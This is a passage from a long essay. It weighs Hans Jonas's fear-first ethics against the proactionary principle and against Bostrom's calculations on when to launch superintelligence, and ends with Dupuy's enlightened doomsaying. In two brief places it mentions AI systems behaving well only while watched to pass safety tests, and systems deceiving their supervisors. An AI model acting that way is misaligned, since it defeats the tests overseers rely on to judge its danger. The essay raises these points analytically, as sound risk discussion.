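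Kelly's method suits most AI products. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its makers can correct it and compensate the customer. The dispute about advanced AI is over whether people would survive the first serious failure and be able to correct it. Those who expect smaller, survivable failures first have good reason to side with Kelly, but those who agree with Yudkowsky that the first failure could kill everyone do not.

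### From a freedom to a duty

More defends a freedom, though he also refers to a "fundamental responsibility" to experiment and innovate. Fuller and Veronika Lipinska go further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They argue that the division between left and right will give way to one between precautionary and proactionary politics, and they offer the proactionary side a philosophy and a programme.

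Fuller blames John Rawls for basing the defense of the welfare state on fear. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would want, above all, to avoid a terrible one. As a result, Fuller says, people came to see the welfare state as protection against threats, when it could have encouraged them to seize opportunities. He wants a state that teaches its citizens to take risks as entrepreneurs do. He thinks they should see humanity as an experienced gambler who keeps raising the stakes, loses only what it can bear to lose, and learns from each bet. He suggests measuring progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risks.

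Fuller argues that people now alive owe their comforts to ancestors whose experiments were risky and often violent. He thinks they should show themselves worthy by taking comparable risks, with better monitoring and proper compensation for the people harmed. Jonas also starts from what people have inherited, but concludes that they must pass it on intact. Fuller's argument gives some support to bold medical trials or new kinds of power station. It gives little support to gambling with everyone's life, because no ancestor could have done that before the nuclear age. Someone who risks only what they can bear to lose would also refuse that gamble, though if they keep raising the stakes they may eventually face it.

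The duty to take part is less settled than the word "imperative" suggests. In the interview, Fuller refers to a "right" or "duty" of citizens to be active in science. The sociologist Matthew David and Dora Meredith, in their *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, take the book to claim that people have both a right and an obligation to enhance themselves. But in a piece on the Lifeboat Foundation website, Fuller prefers a right to take part in research, which he credits to the bioethicist Sarah Chan. A right lets people organise and bring their own concerns to scientists, whereas under a duty they wait for scientists to call on them.

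David and Meredith object that the public lacks the information it would need to steer science. They also doubt the theology behind Fuller and Lipinska's book, which holds that humans should become godlike. People have imagined God in many ways, they argue, so no single way of imitating him can be imperative. They do credit Fuller and Lipinska with caring about fairness, which they think most transhumanists leave to the market.

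A sharper objection comes from a debate about medical research, in which the bioethicist John Harris defended a duty to take part partly on the ground that everyone benefits. In *Experimental Subjects in the Next Revolution*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Dale Carrico replied that the victims of abusive research plainly do not benefit as other people do. He added that people who praise the long-term rewards of development tend to forget those who suffered along the way. The same reply applies to Fuller's debt, since some of the people who suffered for present comforts never received anything. Fuller's answer is compensation, which works for the injured and to some extent for the families of the dead, but would be impossible if humanity were extinct.

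Fuller also doubts forecasts of doom because scientists keep replacing their models. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, which reprints an article of his, he writes that if a model predicts the end of the world in fifty years, the model will be gone in twenty-five. This is a reason to distrust the date, but the next model may predict something worse. It is also a reason to distrust forecasts of cures and abundance. Jonas agreed that long-range forecasts are unreliable, and he concluded that the bad ones should have priority when everything is at stake. The unreliability of forecasts therefore can't by itself decide between him and Fuller.

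Fuller also argues that in a changing world, a species that fails to change will die out. More (2006) makes a milder claim, defending the freedom to innovate as critical to survival because new natural and man-made threats keep arising. If they are right that refusing a technology endangers humanity as a whole, the paralysis objection applies even to Jonas's narrow rule. But neither author estimates how large the danger of failing to change is. The claim is plausible for a society that gives up invention for centuries, but much weaker against a pause of a few years in one kind of research, during which scientists could keep working on vaccines and asteroids.

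### Do the two principles guide anyone?

In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) doubt that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ as much as More thinks. Their main example is hydraulic fracturing, in which engineers force liquid into rock to release gas. Drilling too soon may contaminate the groundwater, but waiting too long deprives people of the gas.

Holbrook and Briggle first give a cynical account, in which people use each principle to disguise what they already want. For an environmentalist the worst outcome is pollution, and for an investor it is financial loss, so both can call themselves precautionary while demanding opposite policies. People also change principles to suit the case. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is cautious about fracking but adventurous about solar power.

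The same reasoning can apply to AI. A laboratory that fears a reckless rival can present its own haste as caution by arguing that the worst outcome is for the rival to develop the technology first.

Holbrook and Briggle also see a hopeful use for the principles, which can help people state the values they disagree about, provided that nobody treats them as procedures for turning facts into a verdict. A principle may guide a judgement but can't replace one, and a person who lets a rule settle a question in advance has not really decided anything.

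Holbrook and Briggle place precaution and proaction on one scale of how much people should know before they act. No serious participant in the debate takes either extreme. More does not want companies to release unknown chemicals, and no regulator wants to close all industry. Holbrook and Briggle suggest discussing the burden of risk instead of the burden of proof, meaning who must reduce the uncertainty, who would suffer which harms, and who would remedy them.

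Fuller and Lipinska answered Holbrook and Briggle by e-mail in March 2013, in a discussion published as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013). Lipinska objected that assessing a risk differs from deciding whether to accept it. She said that supporters of both principles want scientific assessment, but someone must then press "the green or the red button", and the principles differ over that decision.

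Fuller thought the real disagreement was about what human beings are for. He described precautionaries as seeing people as part of nature, and proactionaries as seeing them as beings who give nature its meaning and should keep surpassing themselves. He accepted that a principle alone can't settle a decision, because judges weigh principles against one another, but he said it still matters which one they start from. A regulator may presume that fracking is bad until drillers show that the damage would be small, or presume that it is good until opponents show that damage is probable.

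Holbrook replied that this would bring into policy one particular philosophy and its fixed view of humanity's future. He has a point, since few regulators licensing a gas well would want to decide first whether people are "deities in need of more resources."

Fuller has the stronger argument about the importance of the starting point, at least for AI. The initial presumption matters little when evidence can soon settle a question, but it largely determines the decision when evidence may arrive late or never. It is therefore odd that More, in 2006, called his principle "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". The principle puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so it favours innovation whenever neither side can prove its case.

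### The argument reaches AI policy

Opponents of AI regulation later used much of this reasoning, whether or not they got it from More. In 2019 *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that governments should let developers proceed by default and deal with particular harms as they appear. Policymakers at the time were mostly debating technologies such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, where courts and regulators can correct mistakes, so the case for learning from use was fairly strong.

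The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to the most powerful AI systems in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, seven months after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. He lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented a form of murder. More had asked governments to count such deaths as a harm of delay. Andreessen treats the delay itself as a crime, which implies a very strong duty to progress.

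Like Sunstein's argument, Andreessen's charge depends on counting deaths from delay and deaths from haste equally. Anyone who does so must also hold developers responsible for any deaths their haste causes. Andreessen avoids this difficulty by denying the danger. In a June 2023 essay, he had argued that AI is only mathematics and code, with no motive to kill anyone. So the manifesto is little help to a reader who thinks the danger is real and wants to know how to weigh it against the cures.

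By 2025 the American government was using similar language. In January President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, described a race that the United States had to win and told agencies to remove rules that slowed developers down. But it also told officials to test the most advanced systems for national security threats and backed research on controlling them. Max More might approve of the combination, since such tests could produce the evidence he requires before anyone restricts a technology.

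### Hope and emancipation

Jonas also had critics on the left, who cared less about the freedom of inventors. The German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1885–1977) wrote *The Principle of Hope* largely in American exile and published it in three volumes in the 1950s. Bloch collected daydreams, fairy tales, art and plans for ideal societies, and found in all of them a sense of something that does not yet exist but could. He thought this hope should guide people in making history, provided they informed it by studying what their circumstances allowed. Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Principle of Responsibility"), is a reply to Bloch's, and much of the end of Jonas's book argues against Bloch.

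Bloch died before Jonas's book appeared, but his work suggests an objection to the heuristics of fear. Jonas says that people discover what they value by imagining its loss. On Bloch's view, they also discover it by imagining what they have never had. People born into serfdom could not learn the value of freedom by fearing to lose it. If Bloch is right, a method that consults fear first will tend to find reasons to protect what exists and may miss what is wrong with it.

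Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), a philosopher in Frankfurt, made a related objection directly to Jonas in the 1980s. Apel held that anyone who argues seriously belongs to a real community of speakers and also appeals to an ideal one, in which everybody affected could take part as an equal. He concluded that people have a duty to keep the real community alive and a duty to bring it closer to the ideal. Apel accepted that the survival of humanity had become a moral problem, but thought that Jonas defended survival and neglected emancipation.

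Apel's objection is also practical, because survival may require emancipation. Governments can protect the planet only if billions of people cooperate, and people who are poor and have no say in the rules have little reason to help. A few powerful states could, for example, impose a halt on AI by tracking chips and threatening data centres, but countries that had no part in the decision and expected AI to bring them doctors and teachers would have strong reason to evade it.

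For Apel, unlike Andreessen, progress means more people having a real share in the decisions that affect them, which a faster chip does not by itself bring about. Apel's reasoning could support a pause in AI development if the people affected had agreed to it, and it could condemn a race in which a handful of companies decide for everyone. It counts against Jonas only if Jonas's rule would have an elite impose restraint on everyone else. Jonas is vulnerable on that point, since even Guillaume, who is sympathetic to him, sees a tension between Jonas's ethics and democratic procedure.

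## What a delay of advanced AI would cost people alive today

More asked governments to count the harm that a restriction does, and Andreessen called some of that harm murder. Neither estimated how large that harm is, or how much danger people should accept to avoid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to do both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the new paper, he argues that even if the chance of extinction is very high, people alive today might still live longer on average if laboratories went ahead with building it.

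He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far outdo them. He doesn't define either term precisely, because his argument doesn't depend on the difference.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison some writers make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette goes home unharmed, so hardly any prize could justify playing, but people who refuse to build advanced AI will die anyway. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and most people now alive will die within a few decades.

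He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. With it, the patient may die during surgery, but would gain many years in better health if he survives. Whether he should have the operation depends on the risk, how much life he would gain, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

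Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to a risky operation for a fatal condition. Everyone does have such a condition, ageing, but nearly all of his result depends on the forecast that AI would cure it. The analogy also breaks down on consent, because a patient accepts the risk only for himself, while launching advanced AI would expose people who had refused it.

Bostrom calculates from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is the early death of eight billion people, with no added loss for generations who would never be born. Jonas's idea of a total stake therefore plays no part in the calculation. Bostrom doesn't claim that this view is the whole of ethics, and he leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work. In 2003 he argued that, counting future generations, even a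 very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### The go/no-go calculation

In Bostrom's simplest model, people can launch advanced AI now or never. If they never launch it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If they launch it and it goes well, he assumes new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that risk, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

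Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. So launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

For the general formula, let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. If these chances stay constant, people have 1/m₀ years left on average without AI and 1/m₁ with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

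(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which means x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after success were twice as good as it is now, the limit would rise from 97 to 98.6 per cent in the long-life case, and from 33 to 67 per cent in the case where people gain only 20 years.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk. In an online exchange about the paper, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, a critic quotes his reply that he did not mean this model to show that such a risk is "acceptable". The model has only two options and leaves out waiting until the risk is lower, which his later models include.

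### What the 97 per cent depends on

Rejuvenation is the assumption that matters most. A superintelligence might cure many diseases and still fail to stop ageing, and the 20-year case shows how far the limit then falls. The same formula can include doubt about rejuvenation. If there is a 10 per cent chance that success brings 1,400 years, and otherwise nobody lives any longer than now, the average after success is 176 years and the limit is 77 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the average is about 54 years and the limit is 25 per cent. So the benefit is large enough to justify a big risk even for people who think it unlikely. Readers who are wary of arguments that depend on a small chance of a huge benefit have the same reason to be wary of this one.

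The 1,400-year figure also depends on everyone alive receiving the treatment soon. If only people in rich countries could afford it, the average would be much lower. Bostrom regards 1,400 as conservative because AI might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. But the limit is already 97 per cent, so a longer life could raise it very little.

In this model, a launch can lead only to a long healthy life or sudden death. Some online readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. Adding that outcome would lower the limit by an amount nobody can calculate. However, Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of building an AI with the wrong aims could be higher than x, because x is the chance that everyone dies and such an AI might leave some people alive.

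### When waiting pays

Advanced AI may be worth developing but better developed later, just as a heart patient may do best to have an operation in a later year. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, and asks how long people should wait for that research.

A simplified rule, which is not Bostrom's own formula, shows the reasoning. Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability P, and that each year of safety research cuts P by a proportion g. Let m be the background hazard, here the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes while waiting. If the prize is enormous, what matters is the chance of reaching it. That chance is 1 − P for someone who launches today. Someone who waits a year must survive the year and then survive a safer launch, so the chance is (1 − m) × (1 − P + gP). Waiting is better if the second number is larger.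 After multiplying out and dropping the tiny product of m, g and P, this becomes

g × P/(1 − P) > m.

The left side is the proportional improvement in the chance of success from a year of research, and the right side is the share of people who die during that year.

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. If P is 50 per cent, P/(1 − P) is 1 and the left side is 10 per cent, which is more than m, so waiting is better. If P is 20 per cent, P/(1 − P) is a quarter and the left side is 2.5 per cent, which equals m. On these assumptions, waiting is better until the risk has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, which takes about nine years.

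Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for this case. His answer is slightly longer because the years people live while waiting also count for something in his model. Starting from 20 per cent, where the simplified rule says to launch at once, he finds a best wait of about eight months, and starting from 80 per cent he finds 13.8 years. (One entry in the table looks like a mistake. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year it gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80 per cent, but his formula gives about 31.)

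By Bostrom's calculation, the best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the risk of failure starts at 50 per cent and research halves it every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, since a year of waiting would improve the chance of success by 1 per cent while 2.5 per cent of people died. This result is uncomfortable because it gives the people who know least about making AI safe no reason to wait.

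The same critic coded the model and tried a case in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. The best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 per cent, which gives people alive today an average of 774 years of life. The critic would rather wait a few decades until the risk is near zero. On Bostrom's assumptions, a 40-year wait would cut that average to roughly 500 years, because nearly two-thirds of people alive today would die before the launch.

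The critic also suggests that a society using the model would never launch, because it would calculate the same delay every year. But as long as research makes progress, each year's calculation would start from a lower risk, and the remaining wait would be a year shorter. Bostrom mentions two other ways a society might put off the launch for ever. People tend to give too much weight to immediate dangers, so they may postpone it every time the date arrives. And if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reason to wait.

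The background hazard of 2.5 per cent is doubtful. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The average person may have 40 years left, but far fewer than one person in 40 (2.5 per cent) dies each year, because most people die old. If m is 0.8 per cent, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait under the rule is 19 years, when the risk reaches about 7 per cent. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than that, but still much longer than nine years. Bostrom's constant hazard therefore overstates the harm of delay.

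### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst off

Bostrom then changes what the calculation counts. The online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these optimal waiting times, in years. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What counts | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
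|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 | 13.8 | launch at once | 14.3 |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of distance | 11.3 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 | 11.1 | launch at once | 27.1 |
| People are averse to risk | 8.4 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 31.7 |

Discounting has the largest effect. If each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The go/no-go limit then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If there is also only a 10 per cent chance that success brings rejuvenation, the limit falls to 7 per cent. A reader who values a year of life in 2300 as much as one in 2030 can ignore these figures, but many people care less about the far future.

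Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high, which holds if safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year or more. If research is much slower, a 3 per cent rate is enough to produce waits of 29 and 76 years. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life after success would be far better than life now, because impatient people want that life sooner.

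Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though on average they would lose no years. Bostrom allows for this with estimates from health economics, in which an extra year matters less the more years a person already has. On his middle estimate, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. In the table, this adjustment adds a year or two to the waits if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and more than four years if it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent. But the estimates describe how people think about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of 1,400 years.

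Individuals also differ greatly from the average. On the simplified rule, if the risk from launching falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year should want a launch once that risk is down to 50 per cent. A healthy 22-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent, should want to wait until it is below 1 per cent. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have reason to prefer an earlier launch. He thinks the best date overall also moves earlier if policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend.

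Bostrom considers an opposing view, the "full cup", on which a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value being alive, but not how they would value centuries more of life.

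### A short pause late or a long one early

These calculations assume that safety research progresses steadily, which Bostrom thinks unlikely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a laboratory has built AGI, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the following five years, and 2 per cent from then on.

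Under the simplified rule, when the risk is falling at 70 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 3 per cent, but when it is falling at 2 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 56 per cent. So the best pause starts when AGI is ready and usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

One of Bostrom's scenarios has AGI arriving in five years, with the risk of extinction starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 20 per cent. If people could speed up the arrival of AGI, the best policy in this scenario would be to skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. By his assumed rates, they would then launch with a risk of about 26 per cent, accepting six more points of risk to get the benefits five years sooner. His motto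 for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for pausing late. Bostrom assumes his rates rather than measuring them, and he assumes the windfall will be just as large if researchers have had less time to prepare. If they need years of work on weaker systems before they know how to examine a stronger one, hurrying would waste the windfall. A laboratory that hurries must also be able to pause once it reaches advanced AI. Bostrom says the leading laboratory has a lead of only a few months, which might cover the shortest of his pauses but not one of 1.3 years.

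The best length for a pause also depends on the background risk of death. If systems close to AGI helped people make biological weapons or start wars, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter. If doctors learned to slow ageing without AGI, the best pause could be much longer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. He treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main tables leave out the chance that medicine alone will make delay less deadly.

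He also adds safety tests. The system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, and at the start nobody knows which. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence. The best launch date is then sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

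Testing quantifies Sunstein's suggestion that people should give something up to keep their options open while they learn more. But the value of keeping them open also depends on the people in charge acting on a bad result, as Bostrom points out, and on a dangerous system being unable to pass by behaving well only while researchers are watching.

### How a pause can do harm

In his models, Bostrom assumes that people can simply choose the launch date. In practice, a pause needs laws, treaties or agreements between rivals, and he lists more than a dozen ways these could go wrong.

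If governments pause AI development too early and nothing goes wrong, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A short pause may also turn into a permanent ban that nobody formally decided on.

A delay may also lead developers to move to countries with fewer scruples or to continue in secret. If a ban exempts national security, armies may take over the most advanced work, and they would be less open and perhaps less skilled at making systems safe. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might use its powers for other purposes.

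A pause could also make the eventual launch of advanced AI riskier. If engineers keep improving chips and methods during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ends, leaving society less time to get used to weaker systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists this problem, called hardware overhang, among the factors that could increase the danger from AI.

For these reasons Bostrom prefers that the leading laboratory use its own lead to take extra precautions. That needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He is more worried about a government ban, which could outlast its purpose. A worldwide ban would do most to prevent evasion, but it would be the hardest to lift. He sees some promise in a limited agreement if the United States and China are equally advanced in AI when the danger arrives. Both could stop large training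 runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

The list doesn't show that pauses do harm on balance, since Bostrom gives no probabilities for the failures. Some of the failures could also be reasons to design a pause better. For example, an agreement that covered chips as well as training would reduce the overhang. He also admits that calls for a pause might do good even if they fail, by bringing more money to safety research.

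### Counting humanity as a whole

Other models apply similar arithmetic to the survival of humanity instead of individual lives. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other threats to humanity that accumulate during a delay. As in the waiting rule, the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. But the hazard here is the yearly chance of human extinction, which is presumably far lower than any person's yearly chance of dying.

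Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year. If research cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, the rule is to wait until that risk is about 1 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors, who care about their own survival, should accept a higher risk. He worries that safety research may not always make humanity safer if it encourages such people to launch.

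*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying advanced AI lowers the total existential risk if AI is more dangerous than other threats, such as engineered diseases, but raises it if those threats are worse.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In 2007, he and Robert Hall argued that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while extra years of life keep their value, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. In a 2016 paper, *Life and Growth*, he showed that a society can therefore do best by slowing its growth or directing research towards safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same mechanism in 2020 to argue for faster growth, because a society that gets rich sooner would be willing to pay for protection against disaster sooner.

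In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a planner who can use AI to speed up growth but must accept a constant yearly chance of extinction while it runs. The planner must decide when to switch it off. Bostrom reports that the answer is highly sensitive to how fast extra consumption loses its value.

A simplified version with round numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year, because a 10 per cent rise in consumption is then worth more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If the multiple is now six, it rises as people get richer, and the planner stops the AI when it reaches ten.

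If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the multiple reaches ten only when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction by then is 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total chance of extinction is about 4 per cent. The two cases differ only in how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have plenty.

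When Jones's model also lets AI reduce mortality, the planner accepts a much higher total existential risk. Additional money loses value faster than additional years of life do, so a longer life can justify risks that greater wealth cannot. Under the go/no-go formula, a planner who expected AI to double everyone's remaining years of life from 40 to 80 would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent for that gain alone.

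## How Jonas and his defenders answer the two charges

Jonas died in 1993, before Sunstein, More and Bostrom published their criticisms of fear-first reasoning. But earlier critics had called him an alarmist and an enemy of progress, and he answered them in his books and essays. Philosophers who defend him have since extended those answers.

Jonas's replies on paralysis mostly address the psychological complaint that frightened people may freeze, despair or stop listening, which his defenders also discuss at length. Sunstein's complaint is instead a logical one, that nobody can follow a rule that forbids every option. Jonas's best defence against it is that his rule covers only total stakes.

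### Fear for someone else

Near the end of the German edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas writes that the fear which belongs to responsibility urges people to act rather than advising them against it, because it is fear for whatever they are responsible for. He adds that responsibility also involves hope, since nobody acts without believing that action can help. Franzini Tibaldeo builds on these pages to argue that fear, properly understood, should inspire a "courage of responsibility".

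The reply depends on the difference between fear for oneself and fear for someone else. A hiker who meets a bear may run away or freeze, but a father who is frightened because his small daughter is walking towards a busy road runs towards the danger. Jonas's model of responsibility is close to the father's case. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas treats the care of a newborn child as the original form of all responsibility, because the child's helplessness is enough to show an adult what he must do.

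But parents feel this fear without trying. Jonas makes it a duty to cultivate the same fear for distant generations, an odd demand, since nobody can become afraid on command. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, takes the demand to concern the imagination, which people can partly control. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can recall it whenever she approaches the same junction, and so drive more carefully. Ferguson finds support in Aristotle, who held that fear makes a distant evil seem close and inclines people to deliberate about what to do. Aristotle also recognized that strong emotion can make people act too soon, and compared people in its grip to servants who run off before they have heard the whole instruction.

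Jonas thought only some dangers needed this effort. He worried less about nuclear war than about the slow exhaustion of the planet, because ordinary fear for one's own life helps to prevent a war. By the same reasoning, people who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years do not need to train themselves to feel fear, since they would be among the victims. The duty matters more for gradual harms, such as people handing one decision after another to machines until they can no longer make those decisions themselves.

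Ferguson doubts that Jonas has dealt with the dangers of fear. Frightened people may become tired or resentful, or deny that there is a problem. Jonas also doesn't specify who should be afraid, or how much, so his demand seems to apply to children as much as to ministers. Ferguson suggests, on Jonas's behalf, that people can leave fear behind once it has made them think, but he points out that Jonas gives little guidance on how to do that. Franzini Tibaldeo recommends that people discuss their fears in public, where others can examine them. He also admits that if citizens come to believe that democracies cannot cope, they may withdraw into their private interests.

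None of this would help Sunstein's drug regulator, because a rule that forbids all her options can't guide her choice, however brave and responsible she is.

Dinneen points to the last lines of the English edition, where Jonas concedes that his emphasis on fear is one-sided. Jonas defends it with Aristotle's advice that someone who knows he tends towards one fault should lean towards the opposite one. In some periods, Jonas says, people need hope and daring more than caution, but "ours is not one of them". So he offers the priority of fear as a correction for an age that is too confident in its power.

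The argument therefore depends on a diagnosis that Sunstein would dispute, since he thinks people often exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Both could be right about different cases. Parents in New York exaggerated the small danger of asbestos in schools, but investors in a profitable technology may underestimate a large danger it poses.

### Prophets who hope to be wrong

Jonas says people make prophecies of doom to prevent the disaster, so it would be very unjust to mock the "alarmists" afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. "To have been wrong may be their merit," he writes. The introduction to Jonas's symposium paper on the heuristics of fear describes him as hoping to be "a Cassandra in reverse". In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold disasters correctly but nobody believed her, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe him so that his forecasts would turn out false.

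However, a successful warning can leave the same record as a mistaken one. Suppose experts warn that the next generation of AI may escape human control, governments halt the work, and nothing happens. The experts can claim that they saved everyone, and their critics can say that there was never any danger. Neither side can know what would have happened if the work had continued, but they can look for partial evidence, such as whether the systems that engineers tested before the halt had begun to deceive the people supervising them. Without such evidence, Jonas's remark can be used to defend foolish alarmists as well as wise ones.

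The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made this paradox the centre of a theory he calls enlightened doomsaying. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is disbelief. People often know that a disaster is likely and carry on as though it could not happen. Dupuy cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that war had seemed both probable and impossible until it broke out in 1914, and then seemed almost ordinary. Dupuy concludes that the precautionary principle is misdirected, because it assumes that people fail to act for lack of scientific certainty.

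Dupuy argues that people find it hard to take a disaster seriously beforehand because they usually picture the future as a set of branches from which they choose a path. In this picture, a disaster that people prevent becomes one of countless things that never happened. He asks people to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, and to look back from it at what they are doing now.

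But a forecast can describe a fixed future only if it stays true after people hear it and respond. A forecast of doom usually fails this test, because people who believe it will try to prevent the disaster, and if they succeed, the forecast was false. Dupuy's solution is to leave a small chance that the disaster will happen anyway, by accident. He has nuclear deterrence in mind, where leaders may behave carefully because they see annihilation as a fate that one mistake could bring about. People therefore need an image of the future that is terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act.

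Dupuy illustrates this with a story by Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, so he dresses in mourning and grieves in public for people who will die in a flood that has not happened. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that Noah's mourning will prove false.

Dupuy gives a good account of why warnings fail, but his method does not help anyone decide which catastrophe to regard as fixed. Someone could just as easily apply it to a plague that AI might have stopped. The method may also encourage fatalism, since an engineer who is convinced that somebody will build a dangerous AI system may decide that he might as well build it himself.

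### Whether fear makes people act

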